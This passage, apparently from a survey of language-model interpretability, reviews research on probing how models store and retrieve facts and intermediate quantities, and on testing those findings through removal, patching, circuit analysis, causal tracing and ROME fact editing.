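Always guessing the most common first token would score 1.5%. With one biography per person, the probe did hardly better than this until the word just before the employer, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. So the model had stored the employer, but it needed the preceding text, including the birth date and university, to retrieve it. A question that gives only the name doesn't supply this cue. When the order and wording vary, the name is the only cue that works every time. The scores of a second set of probes, which received only the name, closely tracked the share of questions the model could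 answer.

Not every fact needs varied wording. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people with five varied biographies each to the training data and fine-tuned the model on questions about these people only. Its accuracy on the original people, whose biographies had not changed, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding ordinary text from Wikipedia and books instead did not have this effect. The model seems to learn a general way of attaching facts to names, which it then applies to people it has read about in only one form. Mixing questions about half of the people into the original training also worked, giving 86.6% accuracy on the other half.

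The linear relation maps described earlier start from the hidden state of a subject's name. These results suggest that such a map can fail even if the model has memorised the fact, because the model may have associated the fact with other words.

### Which quantities does the answer need?

In *Physics of Language Models*, Part 2.1 (2024), Ye, Xu, Li and Allen-Zhu used a program to generate school arithmetic problems. Each problem describes a graph of quantities that depend on one another, in shuffled sentences, and the task is to find one of the quantities. The solutions in the training data contain only the steps needed for the answer. All arithmetic is modulo 23, which keeps the numbers small.

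To rule out memorised solutions, Ye and colleagues reduced each solution to a template by removing its names and numbers, and used different templates for training and testing. Problems with 15 operations have at least seven billion templates. A 12-layer GPT-2 trained on problems with up to 15 operations solved 99.3% of new problems with 15 operations and 77.9% of those with 23. It almost never wrote an unnecessary step, so it must somehow identify which quantities are needed.

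Ye and colleagues tested for this with six probes. Take an invented problem: "The library has 4 desks. The gym has 3 more benches than the library has desks. The hall has twice as many chairs as the library has desks. How many chairs does the hall have?" Suppose that the model has written the first step of its solution, that there are 4 desks. The correct labels are:

| Probe | When it is applied | Desks | Benches | Chairs |
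|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it depend on the desks? | before the question | – | yes | yes |
| Does the answer need it? | before the solution | yes | no | yes |
| Has the model computed it? | after a step | yes | no | no |
| What is its value? | after a step | 4 | none yet | none yet |
| Can the model compute it next? | after a step | – | yes | yes |
| Can it, and does the answer need it? | after a step | – | no | yes |

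For each probe, Ye and colleagues cut off the text at the chosen point, appended the name of a quantity and applied a linear classifier to the last hidden state. As with the biographies, the probe could slightly adjust the input vectors. When the question came at the end of the problem, the probe for needed quantities was 99.8% accurate on problems with 15 operations and 94.7% accurate on those with 23. Always answering "no" would score 83% for dependence and 92% for needed next steps, so they also scored "yes" and "no" cases separately. The dependence probe was over 99% accurate on both, even with 23 operations. For next steps that were needed, accuracy fell from 99.7% on problems like those in training to 93.4% on problems with 23 operations.

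Ye and colleagues conclude that the model identifies all the needed quantities before it starts to write, but their method doesn't quite establish this. The appended name passes through all 12 layers and can attend to the whole problem, so the network may compute whether a quantity is needed only when the probe supplies its name. The comparison with an untrained network shows that the ability comes from training, but it doesn't show when the model uses it. The model could write a solution without unnecessary steps by finding one suitable quantity at a time.

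The probe's errors are better evidence that it reflects the model's own processing. When Ye and colleagues changed the question at the end of a problem, the model sometimes calculated quantities it didn't need. In problems with 15 operations, the probe wrongly labelled 227 of these 332 quantities as needed, although it was 93% accurate overall. The probe and the model therefore tended to make the same mistakes, and the probe could reveal some of them before the model had written anything.

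The number of layers mattered more than the number of parameters. On a harder version of the data, a model with 20 narrow layers solved 99.8% of problems with 21 operations, while a model with four wide layers and about twice as many parameters solved 71.7%. Probes on early layers could identify needed quantities close to the question in the graph, but identifying quantities further away required probes on later layers. This suggests that the model traces dependencies back from the question layer by layer.

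### An embedding that contains the answers

The biography experiments show when a model can retrieve a fact from a name alone, but not how it stores the fact. A common account is that the feed-forward layers act as a lookup table, which must grow with the number of facts. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) propose that a subject's embedding contains its attributes and that a small network selects the requested one.

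They prove that this can work for N subjects and R relations, where each relation pairs every subject with a different one of N attributes. Each attribute gets a vector of 6 log₂ N coordinates, each 1 or −1, chosen so that no two attributes are too similar. A subject's embedding has one block of coordinates for each relation and is the sum of the subject's R attribute vectors, each placed in its relation's block. The embedding of relation number j is zero except for one extra coordinate, which holds j.

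Attention adds the two embeddings together. The network then gives block number ℓ a penalty of 2|ℓ − j| and changes each coordinate v in the block to

max(0, v − penalty) − max(0, −v − penalty)

If the penalty is 0, v stays the same. If it is 2 or more, the result is 0, because v is only 1 or −1. Suppose that relation 1 is birthplace, relation 2 is occupation, and the question asks for Ada's occupation, with vectors shortened to three coordinates:

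| Block | In Ada's embedding | Penalty | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, birthplace | (1, −1, 1) | 2 | (0, 0, 0) |
| 2, occupation | (−1, −1, 1) | 0 | (−1, −1, 1) |

Adding the blocks gives the vector for Ada's occupation. With the extra coordinate for the relation, the embedding dimension is

d = 6R log₂ N + 1

For 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, d = 6 × 16 × log₂ 4,096 + 1 = 6 × 16 × 12 + 1 = 1,153. The theorem doesn't state the base of the logarithm, and natural logarithms would give about 800. But the lemma that supplies the attribute vectors specifies base 2, and its proof wouldn't work with natural logarithms.

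The dimension grows slowly, since doubling the number of subjects adds only 6R coordinates. Total storage still grows at least in proportion to the number of subjects, because each has its own embedding. In this example, the 4,096 embeddings contain about 4.7 million numbers for 65,536 facts. The construction moves the facts from the network into the embeddings without compressing them.

### What training finds

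The formula gives a sufficient size, not the smallest one that works. When Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects, 128 dimensions were enough for perfect recall of all 16 relations. When the embeddings were random and stayed fixed during training, 512 were needed. In tests with eight relations, the smallest sufficient dimension grew with log₂ N when the embeddings could change, as the theory predicts, and much faster when they were fixed.

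The trained embeddings had the predicted structure. For each relation, a linear map could recover the attributes of subjects not used to fit it. The facts were random, so the map couldn't have recovered them from other patterns. On fixed embeddings, the same method did no better than chance.

Ravfogel and colleagues then tested whether the network was a general selector or had memorised particular facts. They froze the trained model and drew a new set of random facts. They used the linear maps for all relations to calculate the embedding each subject would need to encode its new attributes, and inserted these embeddings without further training. The frozen network gave the new answers with what they call substantial accuracy. A lookup table for the old facts would have scored at chance, as the models with fixed embeddings did. In another test, they edited one attribute in an embedding. The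 model's answer for that relation changed accordingly, while its other answers mostly stayed the same.

The errors of models with too few dimensions also fit the theory. A model with 48 dimensions got 59% of facts right, and 84% of its errors were other attributes of the same subject, compared with the 0.37% expected if errors were random. For a model with fixed embeddings and similar accuracy, the share was 39%. When the blocks have to share dimensions, the network seems to find the right subject but fail to separate its attributes cleanly.

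### A limit on recall in several steps

Each extra step in a question such as "Who is the mother of the wife of x?" multiplies the number of possible routes by the number of relations, so with 16 relations there are 16⁴ = 65,536 possible four-step routes from each subject. Ravfogel and colleagues show how a transformer could answer such questions with and without writing down the intermediate answers. The table leaves out constant factors, and the numbers in brackets are for k = 4 steps, R = 16 relations and N = 2,048 subjects.

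| Method | Layers | Embedding dimension | Network width |
|---|---|---|---|
| No written steps, facts in a lookup table | k | k + log N + log R (19) | NR (32,768) |
| No written steps, all routes in the embedding | k | Rᵏ log N + k (720,900) | Rᵏ log N (720,896) |
| Written steps | 1 | R log N + k (180) | R log N (176) |

Writing the intermediate answer, a person's name, helps because the name becomes a new input token. The model can then look up that person's embedding, which contains the facts for the next step. Without written steps, that embedding isn't available for lookup.

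They also prove a lower bound for models that answer without written steps. Let D be the number of bits in one embedding and W the number of bits in the attention and feed-forward weights. For a model that makes no errors on chains of k ≥ 2 steps,

W ≥ max{(R − 1)N log₂(N/e) − ND, p[Rᵏ(log₂ N − 1) − D]} − RD

where p is N/(2R²ᵏ) rounded down. The first term in the braces compares the information in all the facts with what the embeddings can hold. The second does the same for the routes from p subjects whose routes never meet. If the embeddings are too small, the weights have to make up the difference.

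In experiments with 2,048 subjects and 256 dimensions, one-layer models that wrote out their steps were almost perfect on up to four steps and 16 relations. Without written steps, accuracy fell sharply as the number of steps and relations increased. This agrees with the theory's general prediction but doesn't test the lower bound. With 16 relations, the bound's first term is positive only if an embedding has fewer than about 143 bits, and an embedding with 256 coordinates has at least 256. The second term is zero because p rounds down to 0. The bound is no stricter for the other multi-step settings. The models without written steps also had only one layer, whereas the constructions use one layer per step, so a lack of layers could also explain their failures.

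### What carries over to ordinary models

Ravfogel and colleagues looked for the same linear structure in five pretrained models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Their dataset covered 4,610 real people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages, with 42 relations between them and their attributes. For each relation, they trained a linear probe to map the hidden state at the end of the subject's name to the output vector for the first token of the answer. They scored the probes by mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 if the right token comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on. Averaged over the models, probes at the best layer scored 0.69 for people, 0.58 for companies and 0.44 for films.

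They repeated the test in three of the models on T-REx, a dataset that links Wikipedia text to Wikidata facts, using only facts that each model got right. The probes ranked the right token first 53 to 55% of the time, compared with 14 to 18% for always guessing the most common answer. This is better evidence than the first test, because the facts in that test came from a language model. But neither test includes a classifier given only the name, and in the first test the input vectors alone already scored 0.44 for people.

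It therefore seems that the linear link between a subject and its attributes carries over to pretrained models, but its location and the dimension formula do not. In the pretrained models, the link was strongest well above the input layer, usually in the second half of the network. A real name often spans several tokens, so there may be no single embedding to store the facts in. Real facts also follow patterns. For example, a person's birthplace helps predict their language, and a model could save space by storing such patterns instead of each fact separately.

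For the biographies, Allen-Zhu and Li report that Jiang and colleagues later confirmed the results on a pretrained 7-billion-parameter Llama model. For arithmetic, *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) replaced 0.09% of the training data of a one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model with the synthetic problems. The model learned to write solutions without unnecessary steps and could solve some problems longer than any it was trained on. However, it was less accurate than the specialised models, and its accuracy dropped quickly as problems got harder. These results show that the behaviour can occur in a model trained mostly on ordinary text, but not that the hidden states encode the same six properties.

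The grammar results are the hardest to extend because Allen-Zhu and Li chose grammars much more ambiguous than English. They found that a GPT-2 with only about 100,000 parameters could learn a grammar derived from annotated English text, so a simpler method than the one they propose may be enough for a model of ordinary language. The main gap in the results on facts is that Ravfogel and colleagues intervened only in their small models, where they edited attributes and swapped in new facts. They acknowledge that their evidence from pretrained models is correlational.

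## Testing whether the model uses what a probe finds

A network can carry information that has no effect on its output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the example of a tiny network that turns an input number x into three hidden coordinates, (x, 0, x), and then computes

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The output always equals the input. A linear probe could read x perfectly from h₁, but h₁ has a weight of 0, so the network would give the same output without it.

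The same can happen in a language model. Each layer adds to the hidden state, so information that an early layer used may stay there after the model stops using it. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) cites work by Ravichander and colleagues that found linguistic properties in models whose training task didn't require them. To test whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers change it and see whether the output changes too, as in the experiments that erased the removal tag or steered a model towards a known proof. It is hard to change that information without changing anything else.

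### Removing a property

Elazar and colleagues tested whether BERT uses six properties, most of them grammatical, when it predicts words. For each property, they:

1. trained a linear classifier to predict the property from BERT's hidden states
2. projected the classifier's directions out of the hidden states
3. repeated both steps until a new classifier did at most one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label
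4. passed the altered hidden states to BERT's output layer and counted how many words it still got right.

The control removes the same number of random directions, because removing hundreds of directions does damage regardless of what they encode. The table shows results for the last layer, whose hidden states have 768 dimensions. The input included the word BERT had to output, and BERT got 94% of words right before any removal.

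| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Words right, random removal | Words right, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
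| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

Removing part-of-speech information damaged word prediction far more than removing random directions did. Removing information about phrase boundaries did no damage, although a probe could find them well above chance. Across the six properties tested, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance for word prediction was only 0.09, but six is too few for a reliable estimate.

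Elazar and colleagues also count grammatical relations as important, because removing them lowered accuracy by 87 points. The control makes this doubtful, since removing 738 random directions lowered accuracy by 82 points. They repeated the test with the target word hidden, as in BERT's training. BERT got 57% right before any removal and the same 4.7% after either kind, because the procedure had removed everything in the hidden state.

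Removing part-of-speech information mainly hurt the prediction of function words. With the target word hidden, accuracy dropped from 82% to 17% for determiners and from 78% to 4% for conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% for nouns. In one case BERT predicted "rotate" instead of "and". The model seems to use part of speech to decide whether a gap needs a function word, while the rest of the sentence is often enough to suggest a noun.

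Removal from earlier layers is harder to interpret, because later layers can recover the property. When Elazar and colleagues removed parts of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the word visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. An unchanged output after such a removal is therefore weak evidence that the model did not use the information. The best layer for probing can also differ from the layer where removal does the most harm. With the word hidden, removing parts of speech did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12, but probes identified them accurately only towards the end of the network.

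### Damage to correlated features

The method assumes that the classifier's directions contain the property and little else. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this assumption can fail even when the property's own features predict the label perfectly. Common training methods favour the boundary with the widest margin (the distance to the nearest training examples), and using a correlated feature can widen that margin.

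Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that predicts people's professions and a researcher who wants to remove gender. To put invented numbers on it, suppose that the first coordinate of a hidden state is positive for women and negative for men, and the second is positive for doctors and negative for teachers. There are three women, at (1, 1), (3, −1) and (3, 1), and three men with all the signs reversed. The first coordinate alone identifies everyone's gender, with a margin of 1. The sum of the two coordinates also does so, with a margin of 1.41, so a probe trained for the widest margin uses the sum. Projecting out its direction, (1, 1), gives:

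| Woman's profession | Before removal | After removal | Profession classifier's answer after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | undecided |
| Teacher | (3, −1) | (2, −2) | teacher |
| Doctor | (3, 1) | (1, −1) | teacher |

The same happens to the men in reverse. The profession classifier depends only on the second coordinate, so it never used gender, yet it now classifies only two of the six people correctly. Under amnesic probing, this drop would count as evidence that the classifier did use gender.

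A comparison with random directions can't detect the problem, because removing a random direction is unlikely to damage the profession feature as much. As a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the removed property as an extra input and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered for most properties, which they took as evidence that the removal had been selective. But the invented classifier would pass this test too. Given each person's gender, it could add 1.5 to the second coordinate for women and subtract 1.5 for men, and it would get all six professions right again.

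In experiments on language inference, sentiment and two other tasks, Kumar and colleagues found that removing an unwanted property destroyed more of the information needed for the task when the two were more strongly correlated, and eventually the classifier could only guess. Elazar and colleagues had already warned that their classifiers might rely on correlated features. Their result for parts of speech therefore supports the weaker claim that BERT's output depends on something linearly related to part of speech. This objection applies less to their result for phrase boundaries, because removing additional features would normally make predictions worse, and they didn't get worse.

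### Patching through a dormant pathway

Researchers can also replace a property's value instead of removing it. To patch a single direction v of length 1 from input A into input B, they change B's hidden state to

h_B′ = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B) v

The output can then change as though B had A's value even if the model doesn't store the property along v. Makelov and colleagues show this with their small network. Let B be the input 1, with hidden state (1, 0, 1), and A the input 5, with hidden state (5, 0, 5). Patching B along the diagonal between the first two coordinates gives (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had changed to 5. But the first coordinate can't affect the output, and the second is always 0 in normal use. The patch changes the output only because it moves part of the difference in the first coordinate into the second. Replacing both coordinates completely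 with A's values gives (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on sentences that first name two people, such as Mary and John, and then break off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", where the next word should be "Mary". Earlier work had shown that the model keeps track of which name came first. They used distributed alignment search, which finds the direction that, when patched, best produces a desired change in the output. They searched once inside the feed-forward network of layer 8, which earlier work had found unimportant for this task, and once in the hidden state after that layer. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

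| What they replaced | Inside the feed-forward network | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

The disconnected part has no effect on the feed-forward network's output or, for the hidden state, on the attention heads that copy the name. Removing it eliminates most of the first patch's effect but hardly changes the second's. Such false findings can easily arise in feed-forward networks. In GPT-2 small, each network maps 3,072 internal values to 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 internal dimensions don't affect the output. When the researchers replaced the layer's weights with random ones, the search found an even more effective direction.

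Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that sensible explanations can also count as illusions under this definition, and that the cases found in practice come from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Makelov and colleagues similarly concede that calling the diagonal an illusion is arbitrary in their small network, because rotating the network's coordinates makes the diagonal the direction that carries the signal. But in GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix activations from separate components. Whether or not "illusion" is the right word, the direction inside the feed-forward network failed two simple checks that the one in the hidden state passed.

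### Maps that fit any algorithm

A property may not lie along a single direction, so researchers also use more flexible methods that start from a hypothesis about the model's algorithm. For the sentence about Mary and John, the algorithm might determine whether the giver is the first or second name mentioned, then output the other name. To test this, researchers train a reversible map φ that converts hidden states into new coordinates, some of which should hold the intermediate result. They convert the hidden states of two sentences, copy those coordinates from one to the other, convert back with φ⁻¹ and let the model continue. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of cases in which the model gives the answer that the algorithm would give after the same change.

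Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if φ can be any reversible function, some φ gives a perfect score for practically any algorithm and network. The main conditions are that the network solves the task, that different inputs have different hidden states in every layer, and that every layer has hidden states leading to every possible output. Because each hidden state then identifies its input, φ can work like a lookup table. It can detect which two sentences the researcher has combined and supply a hidden state that leads to the required answer.

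Their experiments show that training can find such maps. On the task with the two names, a non-linear map reached 100% on Pythia language models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. On a simpler problem about whether two pairs of vectors match, non-linear maps exceeded 80% with a small random network. Maps limited to rotations of the hidden state did well only on trained models, and their scores rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy. Sutter and colleagues find this intuitively reassuring but say they can't justify it formally. Moving from probes to interventions hasn't settled the old dispute about how complex a probe should be.

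Testing on new items helps to expose a map that has memorised its training examples, but not a dormant pathway. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the non-linear map's score on the task fell sharply. Makelov and colleagues had also tested their directions on new names, objects and sentence templates, but the false direction still worked.

Restricting the search to linear maps is a common response. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that, at the time, nobody had found a pretrained language model that uses a variable encoded non-linearly. However, *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps more flexible than a rotation can still combine causally unrelated features to imitate the hypothesised variable. In one test, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural.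 But rotations alone failed to find meaningful representations in tasks that needed a more flexible map.

Even a perfect score doesn't show that an algorithm is the only one that fits the network. Sutter and colleagues cite *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) for the finding that several can. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement between a network and an algorithm under interventions also doesn't establish where the network represents each variable.

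### The connections behind a discourse relation

*Discursive Circuits* avoids learned maps by replacing whole activations, one connection at a time. It uses pairs of prompts that each offer two endings, such as "he goes to the canteen" and "the canteen is closed", and then give the start of a sentence. The first ending fits "Bob is hungry, so" and the second fits "Bob is hungry, but". The prompts in a pair differ only in the connective, so it must be the cause of any change in the model's choice.

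The original sentences came from treebanks, and GPT-4o-mini wrote endings to fit five other connectives for each relation, giving 27,754 pairs. GPT-2 medium performed close to chance even after some practice with the format, so the researchers fine-tuned it on half of the PDTB pairs, which raised its accuracy to 80%.

They then looked for the connections that carry the effect of the connective. A connection runs from one component, such as an attention head or feed-forward network, to a later one. They ran the model on the "but" version and replaced the activation passing along one connection with its value from the "so" version. The connection's importance is the resulting change in L, the score of the "so" ending minus that of the "but" ending. Testing every connection separately would be slow, so they estimated the change as

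g ≈ (z_so − z_but) · ∇L

The first factor is how much the sending component's activation differs between the two versions, and the second is how sensitive L is to the receiving component's input. Two forward runs and one backward run give the estimates for all connections at once, about a thousand times faster. The researchers averaged the estimates over 32 pairs for each of 13 relations and ranked the connections by the absolute value of these averages.

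To test the resulting circuit, they patched its connections together during the "but" run and compared L with its value in an ordinary "so" run:

faithfulness = L after patching / L in the "so" run

If L is normally 7 and patching raises it from −6 to 6.3, faithfulness rises from −86% to 90%. For most relations, about 200 connections, or 0.2% of the model's total, were enough to reach around 90% faithfulness. The same number of randomly chosen connections had almost no effect. A circuit for the two-name task levelled off at about 50% on average, so ordinary next-word prediction explains part of the result. For "and" and "in other words", that circuit did at least as well as the discourse circuits.

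Circuits for different relations shared 80 to 120 of their top 200 connections. Some of the shared connections may simply help the model choose between two endings. The researchers also found circuits for linguistic features such as synonyms, negation and modal verbs. The lower layers of the discourse circuits overlapped with these circuits, while connections specific to discourse appeared only in higher layers, mostly starting in layers 8 to 16 of 24.

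The PDTB circuits also worked on other collections, including newer texts annotated in the same style, an RST treebank, and game chats annotated under SDRT. With about 200 connections, they did nearly as well as circuits found on each collection. The chats were the hardest, with faithfulness of only 50% at 100 connections. These results are good evidence that the circuits work on new kinds of text, but weaker evidence that the model has one representation for all three theories of discourse. To build the pairs, the researchers translated RST and SDRT labels into PDTB relations and used the same connectives throughout. An SDRT explanation and a PDTB reason both became "because", so what carried over may mainly be the processing of that word.

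Relation probes, such as those Eichin and colleagues trained on 23 models, show that attention scores contain information about how two spans relate. *Discursive Circuits* shows that a small set of connections can change how the model continues a text when the relation changes. It doesn't test whether these connections carry the information that the probes read, and fine-tuning may have created or strengthened some of them. It also relies on explicit connectives, although relations without them are harder for probes. In an additional experiment, the researchers overwrote the activations in several circuits on 100 sentence pairs without a connective. The circuits for comparison changed the model's predictions fastest, which suggests that they also play a part when no connective is present. But the pairs were deliberately ambiguous, so the experiment can't show that the model identified the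 right relation.

### Where a fact is and where an edit works

Interventions can also be used to ask where a model stores a fact. The best-known method, causal tracing by Meng and colleagues, has three steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record the probability of "Seattle".
2. Add random noise to the input vectors of "Space Needle", so that the model no longer recognises the subject.
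3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the original activations at one token in a few neighbouring layers.

The more the restored activations raise the probability of "Seattle", the more information about the fact they contain. The probability is 0.923 without noise and 0.001 with it. If restoring some activations raised it to 0.462, the tracing effect would be half its maximum.

On average, Meng and colleagues found large effects in early to middle feed-forward layers at the subject's last token. They therefore designed an editing method, ROME, that changes the output weights W of one such layer:

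W′ = W + abᵀ

The vector b responds to the subject, and the vector a shifts the model's output towards the new answer. ROME can make a model place the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden while leaving most of its other answers unchanged.

If tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits should work best in the layers with the largest tracing effects. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* with 652 facts that GPT-J could state correctly. They measured an edit's success as a share of the greatest possible gain in the new answer's probability, so an increase from 0.2 to 0.6 scores 0.5. Success correlated at −0.13 with the tracing effect at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

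One reason is that ROME's average score was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these tests, the choice of layer explained much less of the variation, yet tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the goal was to make the model give the right answer despite noise in the subject, which closely resembles tracing itself.

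Hase and colleagues think tracing shows where information about a fact appears during a run, while editing shows where a change can override the answer, so they don't conclude that tracing is wrong. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and only some happen to do so.

Makelov and colleagues later found that patching single directions in GPT2-XL's feed-forward layers could change the model's answer for the location of the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome. As with the names, the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of the direction, and patching the whole layer did almost nothing. They also showed that a ROME edit is often nearly equivalent to such an intervention. Without the disconnected part, the equivalent intervention scored less than 0.001. An edit can therefore create a new route to the false answer in a layer that never stored the true one, so its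 success is weak evidence about where the model stores the fact.
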